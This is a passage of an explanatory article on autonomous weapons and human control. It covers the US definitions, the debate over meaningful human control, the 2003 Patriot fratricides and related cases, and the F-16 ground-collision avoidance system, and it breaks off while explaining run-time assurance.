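# Safety and Control of Human-Machine Teaming and Autonomous Weapons

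## What these systems are and what human control means

Human-machine teaming is any arrangement in which people and partly independent machines share a military task. The machine may be a program that sorts satellite images for an analyst, or a drone that flies beside a crewed jet and takes orders from its pilot. An autonomous weapon system, at the far end of the same range, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Armed forces want such machines because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator. But law and ordinary morality hold people answerable for killing, and it is hard to hold anyone answerable for an attack they did not choose and could not have stopped. Most disputes about these systems concern how much and what kind of control a person must keep.

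### Five kinds of system

Much of the American vocabulary goes back to Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense in the mid-2010s. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) describes a "Third Offset" strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset counters an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces, instead of matching the opponent's numbers. The first offset was battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second was precision-guided munitions from the 1970s. By 2015 Russia and China were catching up with the US in guided weapons, and Work proposed to regain the lead with artificial intelligence and autonomy, in five forms.

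Learning machines find patterns in more data than people can read. One of Work's examples was a program at the US agency for satellite imagery that searches the images and flags the parts analysts should examine. Work also put Israel's Iron Dome in this category, though it is a better example of speed than of learning. This air-defence system calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire on those headed for open ground. In human-machine collaboration, the machine helps a person decide. For example, the helmet of the F-35 fighter gathers data from all around the aircraft and displays it in front of the pilot's eyes. Assisted human operation helps someone who stays at the controls, as a lane-departure warning helps a driver. In manned-unmanned teaming, which Work called "human-machine combat teaming", the machine does part of the mission itself, as when the crew of an Apache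 attack helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone. The last category is networked weapons that can withstand jamming and cyberattack, such as a small bomb modified to reach its target without GPS.

Work was inconsistent in naming that last category. In the same speech, he described the weapons as "semi-autonomous" and then called them "autonomous" in his summary. A year later, in a report that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, the term was "autonomous and high-speed weapons". The inconsistency matters because a person picks the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon picks its own. Work held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for a human to answer.

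The five were supposed to work together. In Work's illustration, a force fires seven missiles at a group of warships, and one flies high to observe how the ships defend themselves. It detects something that isn't in its library and reports it over the network. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who adjusts the next salvo, including the missiles' software. A person is still in charge, but makes the decision between salvos and relies on one machine's analysis of another machine's observations.

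### The steps of an attack

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from detecting a target to striking it. Lists of the steps vary, but five are enough to show where machines are used. Suppose a commander wants to stop a column of tanks.

A person or a machine must first find the column. Software can scan drone video or radar returns for vehicles around the clock, and people hand this step over to machines most readily. The vehicles must then be identified as enemy tanks, friendly tanks or farm machinery. A classifier can give each one a label and a confidence score, but these reflect only how closely it resembles earlier examples, and whether it is a lawful target may depend on facts that no camera records.

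The third step is to decide whether to attack, with which weapon, and when, given who else is nearby. Software can rank the candidates, match weapons to them and propose a time. It can also make the whole decision if its designers write a rule to attack anything that fits a certain profile. The next step, firing, includes the weapon's flight to the target, and machines have controlled the last stretch of that flight for decades. The last step is to assess whether the strike destroyed the tank, whether it hurt anyone else, and whether another strike is needed. A drone overhead can gather the pictures and software can compare them, but people also use this step to learn that a machine has been making mistakes, so automating it removes one of their checks on the earlier steps.

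Machines can carry out every step of an attack, at least against some targets, and this has been true for longer than the recent alarm suggests. The Israeli Harpy drone, an example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Radar transmitters are unusually easy to recognise because they emit signals that identify them, unlike fighters without uniforms.

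### How the Pentagon draws the line

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but the American one is widely used, as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out. It dates from 2012 and appears, slightly reworded, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version dropped "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

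Everything in the directive's scheme turns on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Nearest everyday label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | Varies; some homing missiles are beyond recall | Human in the loop |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Watch, and stop it before unacceptable damage occurs | Human on the loop |
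| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Human out of the loop |

Strictly, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. An operator who can call off an attack has not thereby chosen the target.

The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Fire-and-forget missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will encounter only the intended targets when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends partly on how well crews carry out those tactics.

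An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and excludes general classes such as a model of tank. The exclusion is the most important restriction in the definition, because without it an officer could "select" every tank of a given type within a hundred miles and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

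Just Security tests the restriction with a hard case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. A person selected the formation, but nobody has selected the individual tanks in their new positions and surroundings.

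A second gap is in what counts as a weapon. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on the ordinary reading leaves out decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for a person to approve. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should include such software once it can select targets and direct weapons without an operator, because the choice to strike is then made in the software rather than in the drone. They have a point about where the choice is made, but their wider proposal, to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, would also include a great deal of ordinary staff software.

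### Why the "loop" misleads

The common labels in the table refer to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs approval before it attacks. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless somebody stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. These labels are useful, but they obscure at least three things.

The same hardware can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. A change of settings or orders could move the drone from one category to another overnight, and an outsider may be unable to tell which mode a force used. After a 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2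 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which their manufacturer disputes.

The labels also describe one moment and leave out the decisions before it. Operators cannot call back some homing missiles after launch, but a person chose what they would hit. A commander who limits an autonomous weapon to attacking warships in an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes has determined more of the outcome than a tired operator who approves the eightieth target of a shift.

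The third problem is that an operator can be present without being in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person in the loop may lack the information or the options to affect what matters, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Supervisors on the loop, by contrast, must catch errors in a process that may run far faster than they can follow.

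Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens both positions. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* links this passivity to operators' partial knowledge, the little time they have, and the way a screen presents information, which can itself bias their judgment. Forces adopt decision aids because people cannot digest the data fast enough, and for the same reason people cannot easily check what the aids produce.

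### What the law requires of people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on states and people. A machine cannot hold these duties, so whoever plans or orders an attack must be able to fulfill them when using one. The fullest text of this law is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary international law.

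Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, military objects, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software can often recognise a tank, but surrender is much harder to recognise.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying the building depends on the commander's plan and may change within the hour.

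The principle of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm, and they must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. That last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

Under weapons review, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Department of Defense requires these reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for modifications to them. Reviewing modifications matters more for these weapons than for a rifle, because a software update can change what they will attack.

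### Two standards of control

None of these rules states how closely a person must be involved in each attack. Two phrases compete to fill the space.

Many states and campaigners favour the standard of meaningful human control, which the British group Article 36 did much to spread. It requires that people understand, limit and be able to stop a use of force, so that they remain morally responsible for it. Supporters disagree about what satisfies this standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report one scholar's view that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough if planners follow them properly. Others insist that a human operator must start each attack, close to the time it happens. A carefully planned strike by an autonomous weapon would satisfy the first view but not the second.

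The US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that trained operators be able to understand the interface and switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. The directive deliberately leaves the appropriate level of judgment open. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

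The demands overlap considerably. Most lists of what meaningful control requires would include limits on time and area, a way to switch the weapon off and an operator who understands it. The disagreement is mainly about two points. The American wording allows a commander to exercise judgment before launch and then have no means of intervening, while stricter readings of meaningful control do not. The word "appropriate" also lets each armed force judge its own compliance case by case, whereas campaigners want a minimum that binds everyone.

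The case for flexibility is strongest when missiles are seconds from hitting a warship, because requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to the loss of the ship and its crew. It is much weaker for a strike that staff have planned over several days. A standard that covers both cases with one adjective rules out very little in advance. "Meaningful" has the same problem, and Just Security finds both phrases ambiguous. States have argued over such wording for years in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

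### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful" human control in a way that engineers could design for. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia makes the process unresponsive to reasons, and brainwashing means it is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its operators and the interfaces between them as one extended process, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

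The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Part of this concerns facts. Let P stand for "there are children at the target". The system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, the system would register that children are present;
- if P were false, it would not.

Both are statements about what would happen if things were different, so a good record so far does not prove them. For example, an image classifier sorted wolves from huskies without error, but its answers depended on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Tracking also concerns reasons, meaning that the system's behaviour must change when the facts change what a responsible commander would want. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this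 with the way engineers usually think of control, as a causal link between controller and machine. A joystick gives a pilot a perfect causal link to the aircraft, but this is of little use if the pilot's screen shows the wrong village.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The model is a drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible during the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance should check beforehand that the system will let them do their duty. If they did, but an engineer or inspector earlier in the chain had failed, that person is responsible instead. Picking a culprit afterwards does not meet the condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination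 in meaningful human control*, stresses that the responsible person must have had suitable training and a technically feasible way to act.

On this account, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop does not determine whether a system is under meaningful human control. An operator who relies on a misleading display to approve every strike has no meaningful control. A weapon with no operator could in principle be under such control, because the reasons it tracks may belong to commanders, designers or lawmakers. The account also allows that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends.

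They leave others to decide whose reasons count and how reliably a probabilistic system must track them. Kozlovski adds a deeper objection. Reasons often fail to single out a best option, even though the options are not equally good, as may be true of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Proportionality looks like a military example, since no common unit measures civilian lives against military advantage. In such cases, a machine's output reflects a weighting or tie-break that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps without noticing that it was a moral choice. A commander facing the same decision can at least commit to one option and answer for it.

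Tracing is particularly difficult with decision-support software. Kozlovski borrows the case of Herbert, a personnel manager with the final say on hiring, who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited program. Unknown to Herbert, the program is biased against Black women. He made the decision, but he could not have known it was discriminatory and cannot explain it. An officer who approves a name from a targeting list that nobody can explain is in the same position, except that someone's life depends on the decision. A common proposal is to make the software explain its recommendations. Santoni de Sio has since argued that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. An explanation would also do little for an officer who has no time to read it or no authority to refuse.

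## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The American soldiers who ran Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the authority to reject a machine's recommendation, but they sometimes had only about a minute to do so. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. All three incidents count as fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

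A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit at screens. Software classifies whatever the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because crews could not engage Scud ballistic missiles quickly enough by hand. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war proud of Patriot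 and kept using the automatic mode.

### The three incidents

The British Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and fired when they received no reply. The pilot and navigator died instantly. US Central Command concluded that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*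 (2004).

A day or two later (accounts differ), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf. The pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy missile battery and fired an anti-radiation missile, the same kind of weapon that the other Patriot battery had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody. The Air Force called the attack accidental, but Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot who expressed little regret and said Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis".

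After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, a ballistic missile appeared on the screens of a battalion near Karbala. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, cites unnamed Army sources who said that the predicted point of impact was one battery's own position and that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Pressing one more button would have shown whether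 the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the crew had only seconds, and the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. They killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to a carrier.

About a hundred miles to the south, another battery's screen began showing White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. That battery also had orders to launch. Because it was further back, it had more time, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data.

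It is still unclear what the radars detected. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation concluded that both batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify which ones. Hawley thinks radar interference created a false track, and that the Patriot's own seeker found no missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a mechanism that could reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of nonexistent missiles. If so, the agreement among batteries that made the track so convincing was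 a symptom of the fault and did not confirm that there was a missile. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may never be settled.

### What the inquiries found

The British board found that the Tornado's loss had many causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that an ordinary descent towards an airfield met them. The jet's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Planners had also drawn up the aircraft's return routes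 without considering where the Patriots were.

The crew was fully trained, but the training had taught them to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Much of this was true of the whole force. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The board also criticised how crews used Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. They would need to do so under a heavy missile attack, but this war brought nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among 41,000 flights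 by friendly aircraft.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, asked why crews trusted Patriot so much. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that it misclassified targets, but the training courses never covered this. Crews practised set routines and got high marks for performing them. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and its air-defence culture emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley had warned of most of these problems in a 1992 paper, eventually published as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

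The Army board also recommended that the officer who gave the order on 2 April be reprimanded for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. His view that the crews did what they had been trained to do is hard to reconcile with the finding that they broke procedures, unless those procedures required checks that the training had discouraged.

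### How long a crew has

A calculation with invented round numbers illustrates the pressure to fire early. According to Riggs, the Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or about 1 km per second. Suppose a radar detects one 60 km away and the software takes 10 seconds to classify it. The defenders want to hit it at least 10 km out, and their own missile takes 10 seconds to get that far. The time left for a decision is the time the attacker takes to cover 50 km, minus those two delays:

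(60 − 10) / 1 − 10 − 10 = 30 seconds

If the attacker flies twice as fast, the crew has 25 − 20 = 5 seconds. If it is a jet flying at 0.25 km per second, the crew has 200 − 20 = 180 seconds. The classification therefore affects how long the crew believes it can wait, as well as whether it should fire. A crew that mistakes a jet for a missile thinks it has only seconds to decide, when it has three minutes to discover the mistake.

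### How far to believe an alarm

A good classifier can also produce mostly false alarms. At the Defense Science Board's rounded ratio of 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile, software that recognised every real missile and mistook only 0.1% of friendly flights for one would raise about four false alarms for each real missile.

False alarms per real missile: 4,000 × 0.001 = 4

Share of alarms that are false: 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

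The software correctly classifies 99.9% of friendly flights, yet about four in five of its alarms are false. For only one alarm in a hundred to be false, it could misclassify no more than about one friendly flight in 400,000. An error rate that low would be hard to measure with ordinary tests.

In the actual war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But US batteries carried out only eleven engagements, so 18% of them were fratricides. False alarms were much more common than launches, and Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks.

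Under heavy attack, the result is reversed. If 100 missiles arrive while 40 friendly jets are in the air, the same software produces an average of 0.04 false alarms alongside 100 real ones. The same symbol on the screen should then be enough to justify firing. How much crews should trust the system depends on the mix of missiles and friendly jets in the sky, and the Army had trained them for heavy missile attacks.

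### Watching a machine that is usually right

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered, in effect, that it wasn't possible. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens, and each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less necessary.

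Besides staying attentive, operators who only monitor a system have to work out what is happening after the alarm, while those who control it by hand build up that understanding as they go. In the Tornado's case, the operators had to do this within a minute. Operators who only monitor also lose skill, because the machine handles the routine cases on which they would otherwise practise and leaves them the unusual ones. Simulators help, but it is hard to invent the extreme situations for which people are needed. These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, unless it becomes so reliable that nobody needs to watch it. Later experiments have measured, under controlled conditions, the automation bias that the Patriot crews faced.

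Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American law had long required "positive human control" of some missile defences, but in his experience developers considered the requirement met if anyone at all was at the console.

People can do better when they have time and a reason for doubt, as the battery that spared White's lead aircraft did. The day after White's death, the battery that had fired saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once and had lost contact with headquarters. It was authorised to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, but if they had been missiles, the commanders' distrust could have been disastrous.

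### A crew that misread good data

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending towards them. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

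Official investigators blamed human error under stress, including "scenario fulfillment", in which people see the attack they expect. Ding puts more weight on the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, had pushed unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of altitude change. The software may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and assigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data, but for the Navy aircraft.

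The Patriot crews trusted a system that misclassified aircraft as missiles, whereas the Vincennes crew misread largely correct data from their system. Requiring a person to approve the shot would not have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, because people did decide to fire. A habit of deferring to the machine might have saved it, but the same habit helped to kill the Tornado's crew. In both cases, the crews lacked a quick way to check the information they most needed, which was whether the airliner was climbing for the Vincennes crew and the speed and identity of the supposed missile for the Patriot crews.

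Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. A contractor fixes the requirements early, and operators try the system only when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. Hawley makes the same complaint but also calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit that description, but argues that the IFF and classification problems, which people had known about for years, do not.

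Even the ghost tracks were less surprising than Ding suggests. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were tracking a Navy F-18. There is strong evidence that these hazards were known, but it is less certain that a different way of buying software would have removed them. Ding's example of success is a program that scheduled flights during the 2021 Kabul airlift, which could have stranded aircraft if it failed but could not have shot them down.

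### The case for automatic defence

Failing to intercept a missile can also kill people. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

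Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks automatic modes are necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insisted on approving each shot would fall behind. Robert Work allowed the same exception. There is also a moral argument for it, since a defensive system destroys missiles rather than people, but that argument holds only if the system classifies its targets correctly.

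The Air Force's reaction to White's death showed the drawback of the opposite policy. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the order made Patriot useless, though luckily no more missiles came.

The best policy is probably to match the operating mode to the threat, with automatic fire against a mass missile attack and human approval when most of the air traffic is friendly. Patriot was badly suited to this because its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement without taking it over.

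### Changes and later cases

The British inquiry recommended an IFF check with ground control after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army updated Patriot's software, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But in 2017 he reported that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

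The closest parallel since then occurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The cruiser had been with its carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. Navy investigators blamed faulty equipment and poor teamwork, but also judged that the captain was wrong to fire given the information available. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and found that the IFF software problem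 affected other ships.

Two cases in 2026 seem to have involved pilots rather than automated batteries. On 2 March, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was now suspected instead of ground-based missiles. On 4 December, another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 after Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely, and the investigation is still under way. Two days later, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Toropin's (2026) *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

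## Machines that assist a pilot or soldier: collision avoidance and combat headsets

In an F-16 fighter fitted with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot flies, but software can briefly take the controls if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. This is a form of assisted human operation, and it reverses the roles in the Patriot system, where crews had to catch the machine's mistakes.

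In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how a recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio three times. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It was the system's fourth confirmed save, according to *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016).

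### How the system works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to an official summary, DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Older systems only sounded a warning, so the pilot still had to act.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The system compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map with an added safety buffer, and takes over only when the path would touch the buffer. Until then, it leaves the controls alone, even if the jet is heading straight for a mountain, because the pilot still has time to turn. Once it takes over, it flies the recovery until the jet is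 on course to clear the terrain, then signals that it has finished and returns control. The pilot can interrupt the recovery at any point.

To decide how long the system should wait before acting, engineers used a measure called time available, which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the engineers settled on 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention shouldn't be a nuisance.

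### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked avoiding collisions only third among the collision-avoidance system's requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

To do no harm, the system must never put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state. It stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow to pull up safely, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Otherwise a faulty navigation unit could lead it to roll the jet upside down and pull into the ground. To avoid impeding the pilot, it does not activate during landings, and the pilot can switch it off. The pilot can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. Collision avoidance operates only within these limits. An online guide by the FAA VAIL project explains that the system does nothing if it cannot establish that there is a danger or that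 acting would help.

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to winning pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up with no collision coming, would probably make pilots turn the system off. Because the system can't prevent collisions when it is off, putting collision avoidance last may well have prevented more of them than putting it first. Pilots also liked having an off switch and a recovery that matched what they would have done themselves. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that pilots would abandon the system after one bad experience, rather than counting on trust as the Army did with Patriot.

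### The record since 2014

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months, the first in a steep dive during a strafing attack. One pilot blacked out over the Nevada range in January 2020, and another did in July. According to Popular Science, the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in the first case and about 4,000 feet in the second, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish it.

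The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), at first counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. Its later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, raised the count to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it on F-16s in April 2026.

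Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but the judgment is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Figures for nuisance activations are harder to find than figures for saves, although engineers at Edwards Air Force Base adjusted the system's predictions and buffers from 2010 onwards partly to reduce such activations.

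The FAA VAIL project's guide states that F-16s have had no ground collisions since Auto GCAS was introduced. That would be remarkable, since these collisions used to be the leading cause of F-16 pilot deaths. But the system cannot help a pilot who has switched it off or is flying too slowly for the recovery, and AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions.

### Run-time assurance

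Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complex controller that is about to cross a safety limit. The complex controller may be a pilot or a neural network. Engineers verify the monitor, as well as a set of safe states and a backup controller that can keep the system within that set, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

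Let x be the aircraft's state, including its height and speed, and let A be the set of allowed states, those in which it has not hit the ground. A jet ten metres up in a vertical dive is still in A, but it is doomed. The safe set S is therefore smaller:

S = all states x from which the backup would keep the aircraft in A from then on

At each step, the controller requests a command u. The monitor predicts the next state, F(x, u), and applies a switching rule:

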